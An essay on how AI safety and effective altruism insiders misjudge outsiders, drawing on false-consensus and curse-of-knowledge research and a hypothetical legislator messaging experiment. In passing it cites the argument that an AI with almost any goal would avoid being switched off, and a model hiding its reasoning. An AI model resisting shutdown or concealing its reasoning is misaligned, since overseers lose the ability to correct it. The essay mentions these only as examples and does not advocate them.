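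Women, Black Americans and Hispanic Americans were less likely than average to know of EA, but they liked a short description of it more than average. So an insider who judges EA's appeal by the people who already know it will hear relatively little from some of the groups most open to it. This may not be true of AI safety, which many people now learn about from the news or a computer science course. But according to an essay in Transformer, the crowd at a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race was mostly men, nearly all of them white. The essay also cites a 2025 report by the organisation Seismic in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. If that is right, the people most worried about AI were under-represented at the protest.

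According to Transformer's earlier essay on insularity, much of the field works in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and some researchers live with, date and socialise online only with each other. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

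Some insiders see this as a problem. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He adapted his standard list of questions as he went, and the last was whether the community had made any big mistakes. The most common answers included insularity, relying too much on theoretical arguments, and putting people off with extreme or strange views. The interviewees didn't agree on which mistakes mattered most. McLean also warned that those who didn't raise a point didn't necessarily disagree with it, since he hadn't discussed every theme with everyone.

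The interviews are good evidence that people inside the community worry about its insularity, but not that outsiders share the worry. McLean chose interviewees partly for their variety of opinion and background, and partly because he could reach them easily. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. Their complaint that the community puts people off is itself a belief about how outsiders see it, and they formed that belief from the same friends, critics and applicants as other insiders.

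Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told the magazine Transformer for a 2026 essay that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are on the inside and everyone else. The essay illustrates the gap with reactions after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house on 10 April. People in the AI world condemned the attack, while many Reddit and Instagram users joked about it or offered to pay the suspects' bail.

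Those comments show that some people cheered, but they came through the same kind of channel that misled the colleague on social media. People who were horrified, or had never heard of Altman, probably didn't post jokes. The essay also cites an NBC News poll in which voters, on balance, viewed AI even more negatively than they viewed ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. The poll is better evidence of public anger at AI, but it doesn't measure how many people approve of violence.

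Even well-connected insiders can get opposite impressions in different places. A former Biden administration official, quoted in Politico and later in Transformer, said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as one step to the right of Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is known for wanting to regulate big companies. The official said that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists "are the devil". An insider who moved from San Francisco to Washington might wrongly conclude that the movement's reputation had changed, because she was now listening to different people.

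### Does a technical field need a dense network?

Researchers have good reasons to work mostly with people they know. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for his team, said he has to vet strangers but not people he already knows. Researchers can also share unfinished results more easily with people they trust. For years, hardly anyone outside the community wanted to work on AI safety, so its members had few others to talk to.

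Some readers of Transformer defended the community more strongly. One argued that every fast-moving field is a bubble, and that opening it up would destroy what makes it productive. Another thought the criticism was a few years out of date, because training organisations such as BlueDot Impact, which advertises on LinkedIn, now recruit outside the old circles. A third pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had offered £15 million in grants to bring in academics and could fund only half the projects it wanted to. These are readers' claims, but they fit the growth in applications to training programmes.

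Wider recruitment should improve the research and give insiders more varied colleagues. It does less to show them what the public thinks, because people who answer an advertisement for an AI safety course are already interested in AI safety. They may also pick up their new colleagues' impressions of outsiders within a few months.

The case for a dense network is strongest for technical work, where colleagues can check a claim, such as that a model hides its reasoning, by reading the code and repeating the experiment. When a researcher claims that voters find talk of extinction ridiculous, her colleagues can only compare her impression with their own, and much of what they know came from the same people. Several insiders may agree because they have read the same posts. A safety organisation that needs to work quickly can keep its research among people who trust each other and still pay someone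 else to run a survey.

Insiders also rely on beliefs about outsiders when they decide how open to be. Leicht opposes turning AI safety into a popular movement, partly because he fears that the movement's other causes would crowd out existential risk. He thinks the community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies in Transformer that Congress will act on AI anyway and will respond to whichever organised groups turn up. Polls already show the public support for regulation that Leicht describes. It is much less certain that officials and voters regard the community as credible experts, and insiders can't find out by asking each other.

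## How insiders reason from their own viewpoint

An insider could meet a fair sample of outsiders and still misjudge them, because she has to infer what they think and tends to start from her own views. Psychologists have found several ways this goes wrong. Most of their participants were students or supporters of a political party, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with AI safety insiders, so applying the results to them is an inference.

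### Assuming that others agree

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get course credit. On average, those who agreed guessed that 62% of their peers would also agree, while those who refused guessed that only 33% would. Ross and colleagues named this the false consensus effect, in which people think their own choice is more common than people who chose differently think it is.

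The effect is only a difference between the two groups' estimates. 60% of the students agreed, so the wearers' average estimate was almost exactly right and the refusers' was far off. In another of the experiments, students imagined being asked to appear in a supermarket commercial, and those who would refuse still guessed that 57% of their peers would accept. False consensus therefore predicts that an insider who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% will give a higher estimate of public worry than one who puts it at 5%, but not that insiders will think most people agree with them.

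It may not even be a mistake, since your own choice is some evidence about other people's. Suppose a student has no idea how many of her peers would wear the board and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. She then observes one student, herself. A standard rule of probability, Laplace's rule of succession, gives her best estimate:

(number who agreed + 1) ÷ (number observed + 2).

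If she agreed, that is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, and if she refused, it is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. The students' actual guesses were 62% and 33%, so they did roughly what a sensible person with no other information would do. But in later experiments, people gave their own answers too much weight even when they had statistics about other people's. An insider has less excuse than the students, because a Stanford student is a reasonable sample of one from Stanford, while an insider, who probably joined the community because of her unusual views, is a terrible sample of one from the public.

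Some beliefs seem to produce more false consensus than others. When Ross and colleagues asked another 80 students about 34 traits, habits and opinions, the difference went in the predicted direction for 32 of them, but only 17 of the differences passed even a lenient test of significance. The effect was strongest for expectations about the world, such as whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in war within ten years, and there was little sign of it for watching television or playing tennis. Expectations about when AI will become dangerous are much like the nuclear weapon question.

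Later studies mostly support the effect. In *False Consensus Effect*, Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári describe a 1985 review of 115 tests, which found a moderate effect on average. They also describe an experiment in which people overestimated public support for their views after reading a news feed that agreed with them and showed many "likes". Upvotes on LessWrong could mislead insiders in the same way, although participants in the experiment who were very interested in the topic were more sceptical of the likes.

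The best evidence about people who do similar jobs to the community's policy staff comes from Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira. In the winter of 2020–21, they surveyed 3,743 unelected members of the American political elite, including civil servants, lobbyists and think-tank staff. Society Today's *Egocentrism in Politics* reports that respondents' estimates of public support for various policies were off by 13.7 percentage points on average. Strong supporters of a policy put public support about ten points too high, and strong opponents about ten points too low. Niskanen Center's *When elites misperceive the public*, an interview with Furnas, adds that officials, lobbyists and media figures all made this mistake. Only 5% of those invited took part in the survey. Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"*, replaced the poll that Furnas and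 LaPira had used to measure public opinion with a different national survey and got largely the same result.

But experts don't always project their views onto the public. In surveys between 2004 and 2024, American foreign-policy experts consistently thought the public more isolationist than it was, even when they favoured working with other countries, so they underestimated how much the public agreed with them. One explanation is that people project their views onto those who seem similar to them and rely on stereotypes to judge everyone else. If so, an AI safety insider may overestimate how many programmers share her fears and underestimate how many bus drivers do. Such an insider would be surprised by Dana's answer that AI could very likely threaten humanity's survival.

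A group can also overestimate how many of its members hold a minority view, as the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey did when they estimated how soon their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). This doesn't refute the false consensus effect, since the researchers who expected AGI soonest may have given the highest estimates of how many colleagues agreed with them. But it does mean that an insider can't correct for the effect just by assuming that fewer people agree with her than she thinks.

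### Forgetting what it was like not to know

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, had 51 business students read reports on eight companies and predict each company's 1980 earnings. Other students read the same reports but also saw what the companies had really earned. Their task was to guess the average prediction of the first group, so they should have ignored the real figure. They couldn't. Their guesses fell somewhere between the two:

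guess = w × real earnings + (1 − w) × first group's prediction.

The weight w measures the curse of knowledge. At 0, a person ignores what she alone knows, and at 1 she assumes that everybody knows it. If the first group predicted $3 a share and the company earned $4, someone with a w of 0.5 would guess that the group had predicted $3.50.

Paying students for accurate guesses didn't remove the bias, and telling them the right answer after each guess didn't reduce it. The bias did fall by about half when students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, apparently because the less biased students traded somewhat more often. But there is no reason to expect the less biased people in a strategy meeting to talk more.

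A later experiment is closer to the problem of explaining AI risk. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, showed 66 students alternating pairs of nearly identical pictures, including one pair in which a helicopter's shadow disappeared. Only 20% of students who hadn't been told the difference spotted it. Students who didn't know the answer in advance guessed that 30% of their uninformed classmates would spot it, while students who did know guessed 58%. Students who found the difference on their own guessed 63%, so an insider who worked out the argument for AI risk herself isn't protected from overestimating what outsiders will see.

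People also don't realise that the knowledge makes their predictions worse. Given the choice, 19 of the 66 students paid 50 cents to learn the answer before guessing, and none of the 19 won a prize for accuracy. In another experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, 62% of participants chose to have their pay depend on a predictor who knew the solution to a puzzle, although predictors who didn't know it earned more. An organisation that asks its most experienced researcher how a senator will react to an argument may be making the same mistake. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of telephone headsets in which experts were worse than moderately experienced users at predicting how long beginners would need to learn the basics. Someone who joined the community last year may likewise be better at predicting how outsiders will react than someone who joined in 2010.

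The curse of knowledge affects some kinds of knowledge more than others. Loewenstein and colleagues used puzzles whose answers seem obvious once you see them. With trivia questions, knowing the answer can help you predict how many people will get it right, because if it surprises you, you can infer that few will. Insiders probably realise that most people have never heard of coherent extrapolated volition. But the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off is more like the puzzle answers, in that it seems obvious once you know it. I therefore expect insiders to be fairly good at guessing who knows their jargon, but bad at guessing who will follow their argument in a half-hour meeting.

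Green-Lowe's surprise at how many congressional staffers had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe fits the curse of knowledge, but he is only one person. The size of the effect also varies between tests. When Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated a well-known experiment in which adults predict where a character in a story will look for her violin, they found a much weaker effect than the original study had. Practice with feedback may also reduce it. When Loewenstein and colleagues showed students how few people had spotted the difference, the students gradually became less willing to pay for the guesses of people who knew it.

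### Overestimating how many people are watching

In *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment* (2000), Thomas Gilovich, Victoria Medvec and Kenneth Savitsky had students put on a T-shirt showing the singer Barry Manilow, which most found embarrassing, and walk into a room full of other students. The wearers guessed that about half of the people there could say who was on the shirt, but only about a quarter could. The effect also appeared when other students wore a shirt showing someone they were happy to be associated with, such as Martin Luther King. They again guessed about half, but fewer than one in ten people had noticed.

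Gilovich and colleagues think people wearing the shirt start from their own vivid awareness of it and don't adjust enough for others thinking about something else. An insider who has spent a week arguing about a hostile article may likewise assume that outsiders have read it. Most people in Engagious' August focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face break-in, though insiders would have found that hard to imagine.

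The students were estimating how many people in one room had noticed one shirt, and members of a movement may not overestimate attention to the movement in the same way. Some of that attention is also real. After Coxon's resignation, an insider who thought everyone in Congress was talking about AI risk was exaggerating much less than she would have been two years earlier.

### Guessing how others see us

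Psychologists have also studied metaperceptions, or people's beliefs about how others see them, more directly, typically by having members of a small group rate one another and then guess the ratings they received. *Do People Know How Others View Them?* (1993), by David Kenny and Bella DePaulo, reviewed such studies and found that people knew fairly well how others saw them in general. They were much worse at knowing how one person's view of them differed from another's, mainly because they assumed that others saw them roughly as they saw themselves.

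An insider who thinks of herself as a careful scientist may therefore expect a professor, a reporter and a Republican aide all to see her that way. She could be right about how people see her on average and still not know that the professor thinks her careless and the aide thinks her brilliant. Those differences are more useful than the average to someone deciding whom to send to a meeting. But Kenny and DePaulo reviewed judgments between people who had met, so their findings apply best to insiders who deal with outsiders in person, and hardly at all to what voters think of the community.

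Rival groups typically expect too much hostility from each other. For *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (2020), Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara ran seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people, many of them American Democrats and Republicans. Participants read about something their own party might do, such as changing the rules in its own favor, and consistently overestimated how much the other side would dislike it. Those who overestimated most were also more likely to believe that the other side wanted to obstruct them for the sake of it. Participants became less suspicious of the other side's motives when Lees and Cikara told them about their error. An international team later repeated part of the work in 26 countries and found similar results.

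The overestimate appeared when groups were competing but not when they were cooperating. I therefore expect insiders to exaggerate the hostility of people they see as opponents, such as those who want to speed up AI development or critics who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Lees and Cikara's results give much less reason to expect the same error about voters, most of whom have never heard of the community and aren't competing with it. Some opponents really are hostile, and an insider who expected the White House to dislike effective altruism in September 2026 was right.

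### Which error to expect

Together, these mechanisms can make an insider believe that everyone is watching the community, dislikes it, and basically agrees with it about AI. These beliefs are compatible because people can dislike a movement and still agree with it. The spotlight effect concerns whether outsiders notice the community, group metaperception concerns how they feel about it, and false consensus concerns whether they share its views on AI. An insider could be wrong about all three or none of these.

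Researchers can use these ideas to explain any result after the fact. They can attribute insiders' errors to false consensus if the insiders were too optimistic, or to group metaperception if they were too pessimistic, as the Manifold traders were about risk terms. The ideas are useful only if researchers predict beforehand which insiders will make which error, and about what.

| Mechanism | Predicted error | What would confirm it among insiders |
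|---|---|---|
| False consensus | Overrating agreement about AI risk | The more worried an insider is, the more worried she thinks voters are |
| Curse of knowledge | Overrating how easily outsiders follow the argument | Insiders guess that 60% of readers can restate a one-page argument and 30% can, with veterans further off than recruits |
| Spotlight effect | Overrating attention | Insiders' guesses of how many adults can explain what their movement is are well above the share who can |
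| Personal metaperception | Assuming that different people see you alike | An insider guesses her average rating from ten aides correctly, but not which aides rated her low |
| Group metaperception | Overrating rivals' hostility | Insiders expect lower ratings from critics than critics give, but make no such error about neutral audiences |

The test for false consensus compares insiders with one another, so it would work even if nobody knew what the public thinks. The researcher should still check whether worried insiders simply have more friends who are worried, since that would produce the same pattern.

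### Good motives and visible power

Insiders know their own intentions, while outsiders can see only their actions. Richard Ngo, who was then working at OpenAI, applied this to the AI safety community in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024). He argued that the community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. His examples were raising a lot of money, trying to gain influence inside governments and companies, giving jobs and grants to people who worry about AI risk, withholding research or models, and recruiting students.

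Ngo thinks nobody can get much done without seeking some power, and that insiders' strategies may even be right. He didn't accuse them of being selfish. But someone who wanted power for herself would also raise money, place allies in government and claim to be doing it for humanity. An outsider who can't tell her apart from a sincere insider has good reason to ignore the explanation and judge both by how they affect who holds power. For example, insiders can see the Horizon fellowships as public service while outsiders see them as bought influence.

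Ngo also argued that the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do. Its members tend to judge actions by their consequences, and power is an obvious way to achieve almost any outcome. They feel that time is short and that the rest of the world will act too late. They have also focused on reaching elites. Ngo warned of a loop in which an insider who feels she must ensure a good outcome tries to control other people, provokes a backlash, becomes more worried, and seeks more control.

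Some readers doubted that there is one community to accuse, since MIRI and Open Philanthropy, for example, disagree about a great deal. Those disagreements matter for assigning blame but less for reputation, because outsiders tend to treat the two as one group. Another reader asked whether going to a networking event counts as power-seeking. Ngo answered that a single event doesn't, just as one grain of sand isn't a heap, but that pitching yourself to the most powerful people you can find at every opportunity does.

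Others found it odd to hear this from an employee of OpenAI, a company that was trying to build the most powerful technology in history. Ngo had written in the essay that AI companies seek power too, but that people already take this into account. His job was a reason to read him carefully, though he doesn't seem to have been protecting the companies. Ngo, who now works independently, has also written that the companies captured "AI safety" and that the community is bad at dealing with adversaries.

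I find the lack of a comparison more troubling. Ngo didn't measure how much power the community seeks, or how much is sought by climate campaigners or gun-rights groups, which also raise money, lobby and recruit students. His claim that the community is unusual is therefore an insider's impression.

A later reviewer of the essay accepted its facts but thought it had little practical value, because American politics will polarise nearly any issue that becomes prominent. On this view, AI safety would have met a backlash however modestly the community behaved. The timing partly supports this. Donors with ties to EA had been funding congressional fellows for years, but the White House memo came only after Coxon's resignation had made AI risk a national story. Yet in 2023, when few voters cared about the subject, critics of those fellowships were already objecting to the kind of influence Ngo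 describes. Opponents probably drew their arguments from the community's visible power, and had a reason to use them once AI risk became prominent.

### Do critics misunderstand or disagree?

Zachary Robinson thinks EA's ideas are strange enough for people to misinterpret them, which implies that better explanations would help. He told AFP that the movement could better explain how it handles hard questions and tradeoffs, and he sees the current scrutiny as a chance to do so because people are curious. The rival view is that many critics understand the ideas and think they are wrong. If Ngo is right, there are also critics who object to the movement's power and don't much care what its ideas are.

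Insiders would be likely to favour Robinson's explanation even if it were false. Someone under the curse of knowledge finds the argument obvious, so she may conclude that anyone who rejects it hasn't understood it. Another reason comes from the sandwich-board study, in which Ross and colleagues also asked students to judge the personalities of people who had agreed or refused to wear the board. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about someone who agreed than about someone who also refused. In the same way, an insider may treat a colleague's worry about AI as a response to the evidence and a critic's lack of worry as a result of ignorance, vanity or a salary from an AI company. Critics can make the same mistake about insiders, for example by attributing their fears to a cult.

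Still, people do misunderstand, as when Ahmed said that the British summit's idea of safety looked hundreds of years ahead. People who think EA is only about AI are also mistaken, and Robinson can correct them by showing them a budget.

There is also good evidence of disagreement. Some sceptics in Field's survey seem to have followed the argument and rejected it. Longtermism also did badly in Rethink Priorities' pilot, even among Americans who read only a short description of it. They may have misread the description, but the simpler explanation is that they didn't like the idea.

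People can also change their minds about a view they already understood. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP that he found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause in effective altruism (EA), but he now thinks he was "totally wrong". He may have understood what effective altruists believed about AI from the start and changed his mind as AI improved; he doesn't say that he had misunderstood them. However, AFP met him at an EA conference, which people who still find the cause off-putting are less likely to attend.

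A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking critics to summarise the community's argument before they criticise it. Insiders would judge whether each summary is accurate without knowing who wrote it. They would also judge some summaries by other insiders, to check that their standard isn't impossibly high. Suppose 60 of 100 critics write a summary that passes. Their criticism probably doesn't come from misunderstanding the argument. The researcher would then give a randomly chosen half of the other 40 a clear explanation and the rest an unrelated text. If the explanation doesn't make its readers less critical, Robinson is probably wrong to hope that explaining better would win them over. If it makes many of them less critical, he is right about those critics, though not about the 60 who already understood the argument.

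## Deciding what to do with the findings

An organisation can run a good study and still learn nothing, because its staff can fit almost any result to what they already believed. Nate Soares and a friend each fitted the failure of California's SB 1047 to their existing views, and Soares admits in his essay for MIRI that the bill's failure therefore couldn't show which of them was right.

An organisation can prevent much of this by writing down the decision it has to make, then what its staff expect the study to find, and only then choosing an audience and a method. Someone independent collects the data and publishes the results even if they are embarrassing. The organisation repeats the study when circumstances change.

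### Choosing a name, from start to finish

A hypothetical nonprofit with twelve staff briefs American state legislators on dangerous AI systems. It calls its work "AI safety", but some of the staff would prefer "catastrophic risk reduction". One of their reasons is the complaint in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* that groups worried about lesser harms than extinction took over the name "AI safety". Others reply that the new phrase doesn't mention AI, and that a legislator from Florida will think of hurricanes. The British public liked the two ideas about equally in Rethink Priorities' pilot, but that is weak evidence about American legislators.

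The director starts by writing down what she has to decide, which is what phrase to use at the start of the email offering legislators a briefing. She will switch to the new phrase if it raises the share who ask for the briefing by at least 3 percentage points and legislators can tell from it what the group does. A smaller gain wouldn't justify paying for a new website and explaining the change to offices that already know the group. If she can't think of any result that would make her switch, she shouldn't pay for the test.

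Each staff member then predicts the share of legislators who will respond to each phrase, in private so that junior staff don't copy the director. On average, they expect 10% to respond to "AI safety" and 15% to "catastrophic risk reduction", and they see a 70% chance that the new phrase wins by at least 3 points.

The nonprofit needs an experiment, because a public poll would reach the wrong people and legislators might tell an interviewer that names don't matter to them even if they do. It first pays for interviews with ten aides, in case either phrase has a meaning in statehouses that its staff don't know. Someone also reads the first few articles that come up in a search for each phrase, since the aides may do the same.

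For the experiment, a university team picks 3,000 of the country's more than 7,000 state legislators, with equal numbers from each party. It randomly assigns half of them to each phrase and keeps the rest of the email identical. Legislators who share an aide get the same version. The email offers a two-page briefing and not a meeting, because if a fifth of the legislators said yes to a meeting, twelve people would have to hold 600 of them. With that response rate, the margin of error on the difference is

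1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 points. The same experiment on the 535 members of Congress would have a margin of about 7 points, so it would miss all but a large difference.

The university team sends the emails from the nonprofit's address and counts the replies. Its contract lets it publish whatever it finds. It also phones 30 of the offices that responded to each phrase and asks what they think the nonprofit does. Suppose these are the shares that asked for the briefing:

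| | "AI safety" | "Catastrophic risk reduction" |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 14% | 18% |
| Democrats | 24% | 16% |
| **All** | **19%** | **17%** |

The director keeps "AI safety". The 2-point gap could be chance, but the new phrase needed to be 3 points ahead. If it had reached 22%, she would have switched, unless the phone calls had shown that many aides expected a group concerned with floods.

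The staff preferred the wrong phrase and also underestimated how many legislators would respond to either. Their 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 (0.7²), worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%. One forecast proves little, but after ten such studies the director will know whose instincts to trust. She should repeat this study after the next election or major AI incident, since either could change what legislators take "AI safety" to mean.

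### What the research costs, and what has come of it

Open Philanthropy recommended an $88,240 grant to Rethink Priorities for experiments on how the public responds to different names for EA and longtermism. The grant covered the rest of the budget after smaller donors contributed through Manifund, a website where people fund projects in public.

One of those donors found it hard to believe that nobody had done the research already. In Manifund's *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, David Moss of Rethink Priorities says that organisations leave broad studies for others to fund because the studies are somewhat useful to many of them but not specific to any. Organisations do pay for narrower work, such as tests of their own advertisements. Moss's team had completed more than 40 substantial projects in under two years, but over 80% were private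 commissions, most of which it couldn't share. Some organisations may therefore have paid for answers that others already had.

The proposal also warned that decision-makers might ignore the results or read too much into them. Marcus Abramovitch, who put the rest of his Manifund budget into the project, worried more about the second risk. The nonprofit's director would make that mistake if she concluded from her experiment that "AI safety" is the better name for fundraising.

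The clearest case of a study leading to a change concerns EA's website. *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) reports how 1,453 American adults rated taglines that the Centre for Effective Altruism was considering for the site. Taglines with the phrase "doing good better" won less support and made fewer people want to learn more. Because the taglines also differed in other ways, a second experiment with 1,006 people compared pairs that differed only in whether they said "doing good better" or "doing the most good", and "doing good better" again did worse. This was awkward because *Doing Good Better* is the title of William MacAskill's introduction to the movement. Rethink Priorities published the result anyway, and MacAskill replied with a crying face and thanked the researchers. According to Moss's updates on Manifund, the studies influenced changes to the site's landing page.

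The effects of *Pulse*, the large American survey, are harder to trace. When a reader asked what it had changed, Jamie Elsey of Rethink Priorities said that some organisations, including his own, had revised their view of how far EA reaches, and that people had discussed the findings when planning outreach. He didn't name a specific decision, but someone from a Dutch group then said that the low American figures had led the group to commission research on awareness in the Netherlands, and that it had already shifted some resources to reaching new people.

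That is a real use of the survey, though perhaps a hasty one, since the group moved resources before it had Dutch results. Low awareness also doesn't prove that a movement should spend more on awareness. The number of people who get involved is

adults × share who know the movement × share of those who get involved.

Doubling either share doubles the total, so the group needs to know which is easier to raise. It said it was testing this.

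### Explaining, changing or living with it

Suppose the phone calls reveal that most Republican aides think the nonprofit is a front for EA donors. If those donors provide 5% of its budget, the aides are mistaken and the nonprofit can correct them by publishing its accounts. If the donors provide 80%, the aides are roughly right, and a better explanation won't help much.

In that case the nonprofit has to change what it does, for example by naming its funders in every briefing and looking for new ones. Disclosure alone may not win over the administration. Leicht wrote in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025 that senior officials were already watching where AI safety money came from, and readily dismissed advice they could link to the big funders. But if officials are going to find out anyway, the nonprofit gains little by keeping quiet. It can test disclosure the way it tested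 the names, by adding a line about its funders to half of the next round of emails.

Recruiting more widely is harder to test in advance, because nobody can prove that a broader movement will work until someone builds one. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators, told Transformer that people in AI safety rarely try things without "absolute concrete proof" that they will work.

New allies may now be easier to find. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were all fighting for the same thing. But whatever an ally says becomes part of the community's reputation. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to engage the public. They parted ways a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners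 that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

Leicht fears more of this if the community builds a popular movement, because opponents will blame every AI safety group for the movement's worst moments. He prefers narrow organisations that really represent someone, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

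Sometimes the right response is to accept being unpopular. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. An organisation that thinks extinction is a serious possibility can talk about it less often or explain it better, but the fact that voters care more about jobs is no reason to abandon that belief.

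However, insiders can use "they dislike us because we're right" to excuse almost anything. Soares, who wants insiders to be much blunter, concedes in the MIRI essay that arrogance and overconfidence can annoy people and cause a backlash. An aide may be put off by the claim that AI could kill everyone, or by the researcher who sighed at her questions. The nonprofit should defend only the claim. Before the fieldwork, the director could write a short list of claims she won't drop whatever the results are.

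### Should each audience get its own message?

In the invented experiment, the two parties responded differently to the names, and each gap was at least about as large as its margin of error. The nonprofit could use "catastrophic risk reduction" with Republicans and "AI safety" with Democrats. If the result holds up in a second test, 21% of legislators would ask for the briefing, compared with 19% if everyone got "AI safety". That would be 60 more requests from 3,000 emails.

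Insiders disagree about whether to tailor their message to the listener. Supporters can point out that nobody can fit everything she believes into a half-hour meeting, so she may as well start with something the listener cares about. In an older forum discussion, MacAskill argued that the best framing depends on the person and the context, and that small changes in wording can matter a lot. "We care about future generations" and "we care about the unborn" could describe the same concern, but they attract different people. Sherman, whose own main worry is extinction, told Transformer that campaigners have to reach that issue by "side roads" through worries about children and data centres. None of this requires anyone to lie. A reader who disagreed with Soares about SB 1047 said that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and would have lost votes.

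In a 2026 forum debate about communications, one commenter had counted nine AI safety emails in his inbox that week, averaging 2,699 words. He admired them but thought that people with only a few minutes to spare needed a single striking line. Shortening a message for busy readers is ordinary tailoring, but he also wanted the community to frighten people first, even by oversimplifying, and add the caveats once everyone was paying attention. Another participant thought that the existing videos, despite millions of views, failed because they didn't ask viewers to do anything political.

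Opponents of tailoring think it reduces trust. Soares worries about insiders who fear superintelligence but talk to officials only about bioweapons. When those insiders come back a year later to say that everyone may die, the official will wonder why they didn't mention it before. He also thinks people notice when a proposal doesn't match the fear behind it, since hardly anyone who expected extinction would ask for annual reports. The campaign group PauseAI requires candour in its *Communication strategy*, under the heading "No tactical self-censorship".

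Alfour (2026), who devised ControlAI's campaign, thinks in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers don't need persuading because they have never heard the argument. Experts had warned him that politicians couldn't listen to talk of extinction, and he thinks the British lawmakers who now support the campaign have proved them wrong.

MacAskill saw a further danger in campaigning on a convenient reason. People who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which is worse if the aim was to spare animals. Similarly, a campaign may teach people how powerful AI will be without persuading them to share the campaigners' concern for future generations. Those people may decide the benefits justify the risk and want AI sooner.

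There is some evidence from elections. Hersh and Schaffner (2013) found in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* that voters rarely preferred a candidate's appeal to their own group over a general one. Voters who received an appeal meant for another group penalised the candidate enough to cancel the gains. A nonprofit offering briefings isn't asking for votes, but legislators probably compare the messages they receive more than voters do. Leicht similarly argues in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that obvious opportunism can hurt AI policy with both parties. In the invented example, two names would bring in 630 requests, a gain of 60. If one legislator in ten withdrew after finding out about the other name, that gain would be gone.

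An organisation can test messages without giving up accuracy. David Manheim objected to the tagline study, arguing that short-term approval isn't the only thing that matters. Moss replied that the researchers had compared taglines already chosen as suitable. Manheim answered that "the most good" misdescribes what EA should aim for, so he considered the more popular phrase less accurate. An organisation can avoid this argument by agreeing on which phrases are accurate before testing them.

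A reasonable compromise is to emphasise different true concerns to different audiences, but never to send one audience anything that would be embarrassing if another read it. The nonprofit could open its Republican briefing with Chinese hackers and its Democratic one with unaccountable companies, as long as both include the same page on losing control of AI. Using two names for itself is harder to justify, because a Republican and a Democrat who sponsor a bill together will eventually compare the emails they received.

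Soares would probably still object that the page on loss of control should come first. The nonprofit could test this by randomly choosing which offices hear about extinction at the first meeting and which hear only about cyberattacks, then visiting all of them a year later to make the full case for extinction risk. If he is right, the offices that heard about extinction at the start will take it more seriously and be more willing to meet again. If the other offices are just as willing to listen, the cautious approach lost little trust. The researchers would also have to count the offices that refused the second visit. Otherwise, the blunt approach could look good only because the offices it offended had dropped out.

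### What a survey can't settle

None of these methods can show whether the AI safety community is right about AI. A catastrophe would be just as likely if every legislator in the country asked for the nonprofit's briefing as if they all laughed at it.

Outsiders can still give insiders a reason to change their minds, but only with an argument or a fact, which counts just as much if only one person offers it. Suppose an aide with an engineering degree writes back that the briefing misreads an experiment. A tally of replies would count her as one critic among 3,000 legislators' offices, but the nonprofit should send her email to its researchers, not its communications staff.
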